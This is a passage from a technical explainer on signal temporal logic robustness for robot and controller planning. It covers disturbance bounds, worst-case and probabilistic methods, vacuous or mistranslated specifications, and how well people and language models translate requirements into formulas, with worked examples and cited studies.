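The margin a robot needs, in metres, depends on how far its real trajectory strays from the planned one. A solver predicts the trajectory with a model. The robot departs from that prediction when it meets a disturbance the model leaves out, such as a draught or a slippery patch of floor, or when the model itself contains an error, such as a wheel size slightly larger than the real one.

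Let e(t) be the distance between the real state and the planned state at time t. If the predicates are signed distances and the plan has robustness ρ > 0, the real trajectory satisfies the formula as long as e(t) < ρ at every moment the formula covers. For other predicates, the bound on e(t) is ρ divided by their Lipschitz constant. Any smoothing error in the reported score reduces the bound further.

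Suppose the warehouse robot's wheels are 2% smaller than in the model and nothing corrects its position. The robot then covers only 98% of each planned movement. At second 3 it is at (3.43, 1.18) instead of (3.5, 1.2), which is 0.25 m from the zone instead of 0.30 m. At second 5 it is at (5.59, 0.39) instead of (5.7, 0.4), which is 0.43 m inside the bay instead of 0.50 m. The plan still works, but the error has used up about a sixth of the 0.30 m margin.

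The condition e(t) < ρ is sufficient but not necessary, because the margin equals ρ only at the critical point. The timing of the margins matters because deviations tend to grow. Suppose a steady drift can push the robot in any direction. The warehouse plan has a margin of 0.30 m at second 3 and 0.50 m at second 5, so it tolerates any drift below 0.10 m/s. The robot's top speed also allows a plan with a margin of about 0.40 m at both moments. That plan scores higher, 0.40 instead of 0.30, but it tolerates a drift of only about 0.08 m/s, which adds up to 0.40 m by second 5.

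### How fast a deviation grows

Take a plan with a margin of 0.3 m and disturbances that move the robot by up to 0.02 m per step. A simple model of the deviation is

e⁺ = a·e + w,

where e is the deviation now, e⁺ is the deviation one step later, w is the new disturbance and a is the factor by which the old deviation shrinks or grows. After k steps, the deviation is at most 0.02·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1)).

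| Step | a = 1 (no feedback) | a = 0.8 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 m | 0.067 m | 0.12 m |
| 10 | 0.20 m | 0.089 m | 0.32 m |
| 15 | 0.30 m | 0.096 m | 0.64 m |
| 20 | 0.40 m | 0.099 m | 1.15 m |

Without feedback, old deviations persist and use up the margin after 15 steps. With a = 0.8, a feedback controller removes a fifth of the deviation at each step. The sum in brackets then never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the deviation stays within 0.1 m however long the mission lasts. With a = 1.1, the system amplifies existing deviations, as an unbalanced vehicle does when it starts to tip, and the total deviation exceeds the margin at step 10.

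The controller with the largest nominal ρ does not necessarily withstand the largest disturbance. Over 20 steps, a controller with ρ = 0.3 and a = 1.1 tolerates disturbances of about 0.005 m per step. One with ρ = 0.15 and a = 0.8 tolerates 0.030 m per step, about six times as much.

MPC is also a form of feedback, since it replans from the measured state. But a plan from a displaced state may have a smaller margin than the old plan, or none, so replanning alone doesn't guarantee that the robot recovers.

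### From a margin to a tolerable disturbance

Akella and Ames (2021), in *Disturbance Bounds for Signal Temporal Logic Task Satisfaction*, simulate a point that starts at (0, 0), moves at up to 0.5 per second along each axis and must come within 0.1 of (0.75, 0.75) at least once in the first two seconds. The controller scores 0.09, close to the maximum possible 0.1, but the point misses the target on a disturbed run. Without correction, a drift of 0.045 per second, less than a tenth of the top speed along one axis, shifts the point by 0.09 in two seconds.

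Most tests fix a set of disturbances and look for one that makes the controller fail. Akella and Ames instead compute a disturbance that the controller is certain to withstand. Suppose the formula covers b seconds, the disturbance changes the velocity by at most δ, and a deviation of size e changes the velocity under the controller by at most L·e. They prove that the deviation at time t is at most δ·t·exp(Lt). With signed-distance predicates, the formula therefore holds for every disturbance up to

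δ = ρ / (b·exp(Lb)).

This bound can be far too small, because L measures how strongly the velocity reacts to a deviation but not whether the reaction corrects it. Suppose feedback moves the point back towards its planned path at a speed equal to the deviation. Then L = 1, and with ρ = 0.09 and b = 2 the bound is 0.006. But the deviation cannot exceed δ, because at that size the feedback cancels the disturbance, so the controller tolerates any disturbance below 0.09.

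For "always" formulas, Akella and Ames have a second bound that accounts for the disturbance's direction. It requires that, wherever the condition holds, the controller can keep the predicate's value from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as the value approaches zero. For a two-second requirement on a simulated Segway, this bound was 0.89, and the Segway met the requirement in all 1,000 runs with random disturbances below it. These runs are a weak test because random disturbances rarely push in the worst direction throughout, so the main reason to trust the bound is its proof.

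*Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (Verhagen, Lindemann and Tumova, 2024) designs the controller to withstand the largest possible disturbance. In its first example, an underwater vehicle must stay in a narrow region beside some rocks from second 7 to second 8 while a current pushes it towards the rocks. The current moves the vehicle ten times faster when it hits the side than when it hits the front. One trajectory goes deeper into the region, arrives earlier and leaves later, so it has higher spatial and temporal robustness. In the second trajectory, the vehicle points at right angles to the rocks, so the current hits only its narrow end and the vehicle can drive directly against the flow. The second trajectory has lower robustness scores but withstands a stronger current.

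The controller for the second trajectory meets the requirement in any current of up to 1 m/s. Verhagen and colleagues give no limit for the first trajectory, so the example shows how the ranking can reverse but not how far apart the two limits are.

The method treats the task as a game between the controller and the disturbance. An algorithm works backwards from the last region, computing all the states from which the controller can reach that region on time, whatever the disturbance does within a set limit. If these states include the whole preceding region, the two stages connect. If not, the algorithm lowers the limit a little and tries again. On a longer simulated mission with two alternative routes, it found in 93 seconds that one route tolerates currents of 0.3 m/s along each axis and the other only 0.15 m/s.

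With this method, engineers don't need to know the disturbance in advance, though someone still has to check whether the real currents stay below 0.3 m/s. But the method handles only simple formulas, without nested operators such as ◇□, and the time intervals of the stages must not overlap. The limit it finds is also conservative, because each stage has to work from every point of the preceding region, including points the vehicle would never occupy. Finally, the algorithm uses a grid over all the state variables, four for this vehicle, and the grid grows exponentially with their number.

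Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, compute a similar limit for an existing controller. They use linear temporal logic, which has no numerical deadlines, and controllers that assign inputs to each cell of a grid. For each cell and input, they find the largest perturbation that still leaves every possible next state inside the set the controller must reach. The tolerance therefore varies across the grid, whereas ρ is one number for a whole trajectory.

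### What happens between samples

The score covers only the sampled moments, but for a distance predicate the possible loss between them is easy to bound. Suppose the robot's speed is at most v, the samples are h seconds apart and the predicate is at least m at two neighbouring samples. A time s after the first sample, the value is at least m − vs, because the robot can't have moved farther than vs. Counting back from the second sample, it is also at least m − v(h − s). The worst moment is halfway between the samples, so the value never falls below

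m − vh/2.

At 1 m/s and a sampling period of 0.1 s, the loss is at most 0.05 m. The warehouse robot moves at up to 1.5 m/s and is sampled once per second, so its loss could be as large as 0.75 m, which exceeds its margin of 0.30 m. It loses only 0.10 m on the straight path between its samples, but the samples alone don't guarantee that the loss is this small. Sampling more often than every 0.4 s would guarantee a loss smaller than the margin. An "eventually" over a single predicate has no such loss, because including the moments between samples can't lower the maximum.

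Deviation from the plan and losses between samples both reduce the planned margin. If that margin is 0.30 m, feedback keeps the deviation below 0.10 m, and up to 0.05 m can be lost between samples, the guaranteed margin is only 0.15 m.

### Planning for the worst case

If engineers know a limit on the disturbance, they can build it into the plan. Sadraddini and Belta (2015), in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, do this for linear systems in three steps:

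1. They rewrite the formula so that "not" no longer appears. Raising any predicate's value can then never lower the score.
2. For every future step, they compute how far the disturbances up to that step could lower each predicate's value.
3. They subtract these amounts from the predicted values and require the formula to hold for the result.

If the formula holds for the lowered values, it holds for every disturbance within the limit. The amounts in step 2 don't depend on the control inputs, so a computer can work them out beforehand, and planning takes about as much computation as it would without disturbances.

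The method is cautious because it assumes every predicate is at its worst at every moment, which may be impossible. Suppose a disturbance w between −0.3 and 0.3 gives one predicate the value 0.1 + w and another the value 0.1 − w. At least one of them is always 0.1 or more, so the requirement "one or the other" holds. But the worst value of each is −0.2, so the method rejects the plan.

In their test, a simulated object had to visit both the interval from 2 to 4 and the interval from −4 to −2 at least once in any five consecutive steps, with as little control effort as possible. Without disturbances, the plan with the least effort only touches the edges of the intervals and has a robustness of zero. When random disturbances of up to 0.2 acted on position and velocity, an ordinary MPC controller that did not account for them sometimes violated the formula. The worst-case controller steered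 the object farther into the intervals and never violated it.

The ordinary controller minimized effort, so its plan had no margin. The comparison shows that such a plan fails under disturbance. A robustness-maximizing controller would aim for the middle of each interval, and the comparison doesn't show how it would have performed.

With disturbances of up to 0.5, the worst-case controller found no solution. Under the system's equations, disturbances of this size can shift the predicted position by 1.25 within two steps, but each interval extends only 1 to either side of its centre. The controller therefore can't guarantee a visit to an interval two or more steps in advance. Sadraddini and Belta got better results with a shorter planning horizon, and their controller uses the plan with the smallest violation when it finds no robust one. Their guarantee holds only if the solver finds a robust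 plan at every step.

Worst-case planning also requires a reliable limit on the disturbance, which can be difficult to obtain outdoors. In *Formal Controller Synthesis for Wastewater Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, Farahani, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues apply this kind of planning to a model of part of Barcelona's sewer network. They require any overflow in either of two pipes to stop within a set number of steps. The controller plans for the forecast rainfall plus any error within a fixed range, so the guarantee no longer holds if a storm falls outside that range.

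Farahani and colleagues use the formula as a constraint but suggest that one could also maximize its robustness. With their predicate, maximizing robustness could never produce a margin. Overflow is never negative, so the robustness of "the overflow is at most zero" can't exceed zero, and it is zero whether the pipe is dry or almost full. Spare pipe capacity would be a better quantity to use because it measures how much extra rain the pipe can take.

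### Scores that are intervals

In *Interval Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Optimal Control*, Baird and Coogan replace each predicate value with an interval that contains all its possible values. The usual robustness rules then apply to the intervals' endpoints. For example, the minimum of [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.9] is [0.1, 0.5], and "not" turns [0.1, 0.5] into [−0.5, −0.1]. If the lower end of the final interval is at least zero, the trajectory satisfies the formula under every disturbance within the assumed limits. If the interval contains both negative and positive numbers, the result is undecided.

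Intervals can also express uncertainty about the task. In the main example, a simulated miniature blimp must reach a square region within 6 seconds, stay there for at least 1.5 but no more than 3 seconds, visit charging stations on the way and return within 20 seconds. The width of the square is uncertain, between 0.5 and 0.7 m. Interval arithmetic covers both the small square, which is the worst case for staying long enough, and the large one, which is the worst case for leaving in time.

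Over 20 seconds, even tiny disturbances would widen the intervals until no plan was feasible, so Baird and Coogan add feedback that pulls the blimp back towards its nominal trajectory. The resulting plan has a nominal robustness of 0.098 and a guaranteed interval of [0.0, 0.098], so the worst disturbance uses up the whole margin. This happens because the objective minimizes speed and control effort and does not reward keeping the lower end above zero. Baird and Coogan also calculated the worst case separately with more exact sets and again got 0.0, so using intervals lost little precision here.

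The protection raises both the plan's cost and the time needed to compute it. With both kinds of uncertainty, the cost was 24.13 and the solver took 241.6 seconds on average, compared with 11.89 and 112.7 seconds without any uncertainty. Solving takes so long that the plan has to be computed before the blimp takes off.

### Checking all trajectories at once

The methods of Sadraddini and Belta and of Baird and Coogan need linear models. For a nonlinear system with an existing controller, engineers can compute a tube that contains every trajectory the system could follow. Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2026), in *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, build the tube from boxes, each covering all possible states throughout a time step. The tube therefore includes the behaviour between samples, so engineers don't need to make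 a separate deduction from the margin for it.

A predicate is true for a box entirely inside its region, false for one entirely outside, and uncertain for one that crosses the edge. An uncertain verdict may mean that some trajectories violate the formula, or only that the box is too large. The algorithm tracks which boxes caused the uncertainty and uses smaller steps to recompute only those boxes. In one example, this was seven times faster than refining the tube without that information.

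This method only does verification, so a "false" verdict doesn't show how to improve the controller. It also doesn't compute a margin, although one can test for a margin by tightening the predicates first.

### When disturbances are random

Worst-case methods guard against a disturbance that pushes in the most harmful direction at every step. A wheel of the wrong size has roughly this effect, but sensor noise usually doesn't. In the example without feedback, 15 disturbances of up to 0.02 m can add up to 0.30 m. If they are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.02 and 0.02 m, their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.045 m. A controller that guards against 0.30 m may then take long detours, or find no plan, even though the disturbances practically never add up to that much.

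When outcomes are random, ρ is random too, and the designer has to decide which feature of its distribution to maximize. Maximizing the average can favor a controller that often fails. Suppose one policy has ρ = 1 in 90% of runs and ρ = −0.5 in the other 10%, while another always has ρ = 0.1. Maximizing the average selects the first policy, whose average is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, even though it violates the formula in 10% of its runs and the second never does.

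A high average score gives some assurance if scores have an upper limit M. Runs that violate the formula contribute at most zero to the average, and the others contribute at most M each, so the share of satisfying runs is at least the average divided by M. With M = 1, an average of 0.85 guarantees satisfaction in at least 85% of runs. For the policy that always succeeds with a score of 0.1, the same calculation guarantees only 10%, even though every run satisfies the formula, so the average is a poor guide to which policy is safer.

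A chance constraint sets a minimum probability, say 95%, that the formula holds. The designer then maximizes something else among the policies that meet it. Here that rules out the first policy. Lindemann and colleagues note that several earlier logics put chance constraints on single predicates instead of the whole formula, which is a much weaker requirement. If a robot has a 99% probability of being outside the zone at each of 100 independent moments, its probability of staying outside throughout is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. Limiting the probability of a violation to 0.05/100 = 0.0005 at each moment guarantees at least 95% for the whole period, even if the moments aren't independent.

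Reachable sets can give a guaranteed minimum probability that a system satisfies a formula. If a set of parameter values has a probability of c, and the tube for that set satisfies the formula, the system satisfies it with a probability of at least c. Besset and colleagues applied this to a car driven by a neural network with random errors in its steering and throttle, and obtained a guarantee of at least 85.3%. Random simulation gave an estimate of about 98%. The guarantee is lower because it counts only one set of parameter values, centred on the average, and the system may also satisfy the formula for values outside that set.

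### Measuring the bad runs

A chance constraint treats a violation of a centimetre the same as one of a metre. Risk measures take the size of the robustness score into account and focus on the worse runs. The value-at-risk at the 95% level is the robustness that a controller reaches or exceeds in 95% of runs. The conditional value-at-risk is the average robustness over the worst runs, for example the worst 5%.

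Lindemann and colleagues use the value-at-risk to compare the trajectories in their hospital example, but now the positions of the two areas with people are uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 in each direction. From 6,500 random samples per trajectory, they computed levels of robustness that hold with 99.9% confidence:

| Trajectory | Nominal ρ | In 90% of runs, at least | In 95% of runs, at least | In 97.5% of runs, at least |
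|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.162 | −0.220 | −0.336 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.149 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Trajectories 3 to 6 have the same nominal robustness, but in the bad runs trajectory 3 loses nearly all its margin and trajectory 6 loses almost none. Only the areas with people are random, so the differences must come from how closely the robot passes those areas.

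The confidence correction affects the last column most. To be 99.9% sure of a result with 6,500 samples, the method raises the required share of samples from 97.5% to about 99.9%, so the last column contains roughly the sixth-lowest score of each trajectory. Reliable figures for rarer events require many more samples.

A risk measure still depends on the level the designer chooses, which here is the share of worst runs it averages. For the policy with ρ = 1 in 90% of runs and −0.5 in the rest, the average over the worst 10% is −0.5, so the policy that always scores 0.1 is better. Over the worst 20%, half the runs score −0.5 and half score 1, so the average is 0.25 and the policy that violates the formula again scores higher. The ranking switches at a share of one sixth. A positive average over the worst 20% guarantees only that fewer than 20% of runs violate the formula, so the share must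 not exceed the failure rate the owners will accept.

### From simulation to hardware

In a simulation, researchers choose the size and distribution of the disturbances. The guarantees carry over to a real machine only if its disturbances match those choices. An engineer can check this directly by measuring how much robustness the machine loses in each run, which is the robustness of the plan minus that of the recorded trajectory.

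Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one, needs no model of the disturbances. Suppose an engineer makes 20 runs under the same conditions. Each run is equally likely to have the largest loss of margin, so the chance that the last run has a larger loss than any of the first 19 is at most 1 in 20. If the largest loss in the first 19 runs is 0.22 m, the engineer can use 0.22 m as a 95% bound on the next loss, and a plan with ρ = 0.30 m should keep at least 0.08 m.

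The argument requires the last run to be of the same kind as the others. A new floor, a heavier load or a change in how the robot chooses its plans breaks this condition. Maximization itself tends to increase the loss. Suppose ten plans each have a true robustness of 0.1, and the model's prediction for each is either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, independently and with equal probability. At least one plan then almost certainly has a predicted robustness of 0.3, and the maximizer picks it. The model's error is zero on average, but its prediction for the chosen plan is 0.2 too high. An engineer who measures the loss on hand-picked test paths would miss this, so the test runs should use plans that the maximizer chose.

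## When the formula does not say what was meant

A margin against disturbances keeps the formula true, but this helps the system's owners only if the formula expresses their requirement. A wrong formula misstates a condition it was meant to express, so it allows behavior that the requirement forbids, or the reverse. For example, ◇[0,5] goal is wrong for a robot that has to unload, because it only requires the robot to be in the bay at some moment between times 0 and 5, and the robot could satisfy it by driving straight through. An incomplete formula states its conditions correctly but omits other goals, such as a smooth ride.

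Engineers notice a formula that is too strict more easily than one that is too permissive. Suppose someone types □[0,5] goal instead of ◇[0,5] goal. The warehouse robot starts 6 m from the bay's centre, so the goal predicate is −5 at the start and no plan can score higher. The negative score shows that something is wrong. A formula that is too permissive produces no such warning, and the solver picks a wrongly permitted trajectory whenever one scores higher than every trajectory the owners would accept. A better solver can't correct this, because it has no information about the requirement beyond the formula.

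Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe an extreme case. In an online survey, they asked people who knew temporal logic to translate a requirement for a car: at some time in the first 30 seconds, its speed v goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One person answered

◇[0,30]((v > 100) ⇒ □[0,20](v > 100)),

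where ⇒ means "if … then". An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so the formula holds if the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds. If the speed is above 100 all that time, the formula holds too, because the car has then stayed above 100 for 20 seconds from the start. Every possible trajectory satisfies it.

The score of "if φ then ψ" is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ), since the implication means "not φ, or ψ". A car that starts from rest therefore scores at least 100 at time 0, whatever it does next. A car that never moves scores 100, the same as one that accelerates to 120 and holds that speed. Replacing ⇒ with ∧ corrects the formula, and the two cars then score −100 and 20.

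### A rule that rewards staying away

Conditional rules are common. *DeepSTL* (He, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) examined 130 STL specifications from research papers and industrial documents, and 60 of them had the form "whenever this happens, that must hold".

Suppose the warehouse robot must follow the rule "whenever a person is within 5 m, speed stays below 1 m/s". If d is the distance to the nearest person and v is the robot's speed, the formula is □((d < 5) ⇒ (v < 1)). Its score at each moment is

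max{d − 5, 1 − v},

the larger of the distance by which the condition is false and the speed margin. The whole plan gets the lowest of these values.

| What the robot does | d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 5 | 1 − v | Score at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a person fast | 2 | 1.5 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Passes slowly | 2 | 0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stops beside the person | 2 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
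| Keeps 20 m away | 20 | 1.5 | 15 | −0.5 | 15 |

Slowing down can never score more than 1, while the score for distance is limited only by the building. Maximizing robustness therefore favors plans in which the condition never holds. Rescaling the margins can change the plan but doesn't make it useful. For example, if the engineer divides distances by 30 m and speeds by 1.5 m/s, stopping scores 0.67 and keeping 20 m away scores 0.5. If the robot can't get farther than 20 m from people, the highest-scoring plan is then to stand still.

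Keeping away from people is good for a robot that cleans floors, because nobody needs it close by and the distance protects people even if the speed control fails. But a robot that hands people tools has to approach them. Whoever wrote the rule assumed it would, and only wanted it to do so slowly. The formula has to require the approach too, for example by adding ◇[0,60](d < 1). A robot that stays 20 m away then scores −19, and only a plan in which it comes close and slows down gets a positive score. Another option is to require a minimum score for the speed rule and maximize something else. This removes the reward for extra distance, although a plan that avoids everyone still meets the constraint.

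The rule can also have no effect on a plan. If the planner's map shows no people, every plan meets the rule regardless of speed, so the robot may be driving at 1.5 m/s when a person steps out from behind a shelf.

### Checks for vacuous satisfaction

A trajectory satisfies a formula vacuously if one could replace some part of the formula with anything and the trajectory would still satisfy it. The robot that stays 20 m away satisfies the speed rule vacuously because it would also satisfy "whenever a person is within 5 m, sound the horn".

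Dokhanchi and colleagues developed a program that checks a formula for such problems before anyone tests the system:

- **Validity.** The program looks for one trajectory that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The survey answer fails because nothing violates it.
- **Redundancy.** It tests whether one can delete part of an "and" without changing the meaning. One person translated the 20-second requirement as ◇[0,30](v > 100) ∧ ◇[0,20](v > 100). The first part adds nothing to the second, and the duty to stay above 100 is missing.
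- **Vacuity.** It replaces each predicate in turn with "false" and tests whether the original formula implies the result. In ◇[0,10]((v > 100) ∨ ◇[0,10](v > 80)), the first predicate has no effect, because a speed above 100 is also above 80.

They ran the program on 87 formulas from an earlier study, in which 30 people used a graphical tool to translate English requirements for cars. Twenty of the participants came from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, and ten worked in industry. The program flagged 19 formulas: 5 for validity, 9 for redundancy and 5 for vacuity. The other 68 may still misstate the requirements, because a formula with the wrong threshold, or with ◇ where it should have □, can pass all three checks. The checks can also be slow, and one formula took 11 hours.

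Requirements that look sensible one by one can contradict each other. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, give two rules for an angle a in a railway system:

- □[3,50] ◇[5,20] (a ≥ 80)
- □[10,60] ((a ≥ 80) ⇒ □[20,40] (a < 60))

The first rule at time 5 requires the angle to reach 80 at some time s between 10 and 25. The second rule then keeps it below 60 from s + 20 to s + 40. But the first rule at time s + 15 requires it to reach 80 again between s + 20 and s + 35, so the two rules conflict.

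No trajectory satisfies both rules, so no score can be positive. The best possible score is 0, which the system achieves by holding the angle at 80 throughout. A solver that counts ρ ≥ 0 as success would therefore report a solution to contradictory requirements. Melani and colleagues present an algorithm that detects such contradictions for sampled signals.

Other cases of vacuity depend on the system. Dokhanchi and colleagues searched an automatic transmission model for violations of the rule that it must not shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds. In 1,989 of 2,000 simulations, the transmission never shifted from second to first, so those runs did not test how soon it would shift back.

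Another of their test requirements was that the car exceed a speed of 80 within 10 seconds and keep its engine speed below 4500 from then on. Their formula repeats the mistake in the survey answer: ◇[0,10]((v ≥ 80) ⇒ □[0,30](ω ≤ 4500)), where v is the car's speed and ω is its engine speed. Any car that is slower than 80 at some moment in the first 10 seconds satisfies this formula. In 1,996 of 2,000 simulations, the car never reached 80 in that time.

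An engineer can apply the same test to an optimized plan. For the robot's speed rule, the engineer would check whether d < 5 ever holds. If it never does, a high score is no evidence that the robot slows down for people.

### How well people read formulas

Engineers also rely on someone reading the formula and noticing if it is wrong. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this. The 62 participants came from an MIT volunteer pool open to the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Thirteen rated themselves familiar with formal methods.

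Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Each case showed a starting position and an STL specification, and the participant chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game for blue.
- No plan can satisfy it.
- Some plans satisfy it and still let blue lose.

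The specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants first received instructions and practice questions with feedback. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always chose the first answer would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, getting most of the valid specifications right but most of those that allowed blue to lose wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. An optimizer may pick a plan that the reader overlooked.

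Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The format, length and depth of the formula made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and those familiar with formal methods were very confident in both.

Siu and colleagues conclude that temporal logic specifications are not inherently human-interpretable and that experts overestimate how well they understand them. The first conclusion has good support, since translating the symbols into English didn't help and many participants would have scored higher by always answering "valid". The second is based on only 13 people, who rated their own familiarity. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

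The 45% is also not an estimate of how often engineers misjudge formulas at work, because all the participants were new to the game, had no software to help them, and faced few consequences for a wrong answer. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods rarely practise checking specifications by hand.

Siu and colleagues also found some support for the bias towards "valid" when they reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, who had asked students and researchers whether a single trace satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic. These participants did better, perhaps because they had training and only two answers to choose from, but they too had more trouble recognizing a mismatch than a match.

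### From English to a formula

Many requirements start as English sentences, which can have more than one meaning. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The duty to avoid A may apply only to the trip to C, or to both trips:

- φ₁ = ◇[0,10] B ∨ (◇[0,10] C ∧ □[0,10] ¬A)
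- φ₂ = ◇[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ □[0,10] ¬A

Suppose A and B are circles with a radius of 1 m, C is out of reach, and the straight line to B runs through the centre of A. In 10 seconds the robot can reach the centre of B by driving through A, but a detour gets it only 0.4 m inside B. Under φ₁, driving through A scores 1 and the detour scores 0.4. Under φ₂, driving through A scores −1, and the detour still scores 0.4 if it stays at least 0.4 m from A. If the engineer picks φ₁ and the owners meant φ₂, maximizing robustness sends the robot through A even though the detour would have been acceptable.

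Large language models are now the most common tool for translating natural language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on translation into STL. They also trained a small model of their own to call tools for arithmetic and unit conversion, because an altitude of "10,000 ft", for example, must become 3048 in a formula that uses metres.

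An automatic comparison counted a translation as correct only if its structure, predicates and numbers matched those of a reference formula. It ignored the order of the parts and small numerical differences. Human judges then reviewed 100 English cases and also accepted renamed predicates and logically equivalent formulas.

| System | Correct by automatic comparison | Correct according to human judges |
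|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |

The automatic comparison scored the general models far too low, probably because they had not learned the benchmark's conventions. With 100 cases, the differences between the human-judged results are too small to rank the systems. But all three systems got the meaning wrong about half the time, though newer models may do better.

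The benchmark also affects the result. On the older DeepSTL benchmark, whose English sentences are generated from a grammar, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 66% by automatic comparison. KGST, a specialized system from 2025, reached 45%, and a version of Ye and colleagues' model trained for that benchmark reached 81%.

Other papers count correct answers differently. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which concerns a logic for what groups of agents can achieve, counts an answer as correct if it is an exact match or if another language model accepts it as equivalent. If a sentence has several readings, an exact match must include all of them.

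In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the translations into linear temporal logic were grammatically correct, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. Since 86.2% were also satisfiable and non-trivial, at least two thirds of the formulas that passed all three checks had the wrong meaning.

Even a translator that scored perfectly on such a benchmark could produce the wrong formula, because the sentence a robot's owners write may not express what they want. For most of their benchmark, Ye and colleagues fixed the formula first and had a language model write an English sentence for it, so the test measures whether a translator can recover that formula. Melani and colleagues advise careful human supervision of machine translations, but supervising them means reading formulas, which Siu and colleagues' participants found difficult.

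### Testing the formula with trajectories

The owners can instead describe, before writing the formula, a few trajectories they would accept and a few they would reject. The engineer then checks that the accepted ones score positive and the rejected ones negative. If the requirement is that a car exceed 100 for 20 seconds, a parked car is a bad example, and its score of +100 would have exposed the error immediately. The method depends on someone thinking of the right bad example.

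Software can also learn a formula from such examples. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, survey methods that do this for linear temporal logic. Bad examples matter because the smallest formula that fits only good examples is "true", which permits everything. Recording bad examples on real machines can be dangerous, but engineers can often simulate them. If the software has enough freedom in choosing a formula, it can also fit the examples by listing the differences between them, which gives a formula that fails on new cases.

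Fushimi and colleagues propose showing people trajectories for each possible reading of an ambiguous sentence. Someone who sees one path through A and another around it can choose without reading either formula. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing example executions next to a specification, but they present this as an idea that still needs testing.

The most direct check is to simulate the optimized controller, because this shows the behaviour that scores highest under the formula. For conditional rules, the scenarios have to make the condition unavoidable. The robot with the speed rule, for example, should be tested in a narrow aisle where it has to pass a person. In an open hall it would keep away from people, so the rule would not be tested. The simulation covers only the chosen scenarios, and someone who knows the requirement has to watch the result.

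Adversarial testing searches for inputs or disturbances that make the robustness score negative. It can't detect that a formula misstates the intended requirement, because it uses that formula to determine what counts as a failure. No search could find a violation of the survey answer.

The search becomes useful for this purpose if a second engineer translates the requirement independently, giving two formulas, φ and ψ. A solver then maximizes the robustness of φ ∧ ¬ψ, which is min{ρ(φ), −ρ(ψ)}. If the result is positive, the trajectory found satisfies φ and violates ψ, and the requirement's owners can say whether it does what they intended. A second search, with φ and ψ swapped, looks for trajectories that satisfy ψ and violate φ. For the two readings of Fushimi and colleagues' command, the path through A to the centre of B scores 1 in the first search. If both engineers had read the command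 as φ₁, neither search would find such a trajectory.

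## When the formula leaves out comfort, efficiency and other goals

A correct formula usually specifies the minimum that a system's owners will accept. The warehouse robot must stay out of the people's zone and reach the bay on time, but its owners also want a short route, gentle braking and a low energy bill. A controller that maximizes robustness doesn't account for these other goals, because the formula omits them. It will choose a plan that raises the lowest margin even slightly, no matter how much that plan lengthens the route, sharpens the braking or increases energy use.

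### What each metre of margin costs

Suppose a robot drives from (0, 0) to (10, 0), with distances in metres, past a disc of radius 1 centred at (5, 0). It follows two straight legs that meet at (5, y), and the formula only requires it to stay out of the disc. If θ is the angle between the first leg and the direct line, then

- margin = 5 sin θ − 1
- path length = 10 / cos θ

| y (m) | Margin (m) | Path length (m) | Longer than the direct 10 m by |
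|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 10.44 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.57 | 11.66 | 17% |
| 5 | 2.54 | 14.14 | 41% |

The margin grows with y toward 4 m, the robot's initial distance from the disc, but never reaches it. No path therefore maximizes the margin, and only a wall or a deadline stops a solver from moving the corner farther out. Each additional metre of margin also lengthens the path more than the last. The shortest path that doesn't enter the disc is 10.21 m long. The first metre of margin adds 0.7 m to it, the second adds 1.6 m and the third adds 4.2 m.

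If the robot can also drive in curves, a semicircle of radius 5 gives the full 4 m of margin with a path of 15.7 m. Every route that stays outside the semicircle has the same score, however long it is.

### How a deadline makes the margins equal

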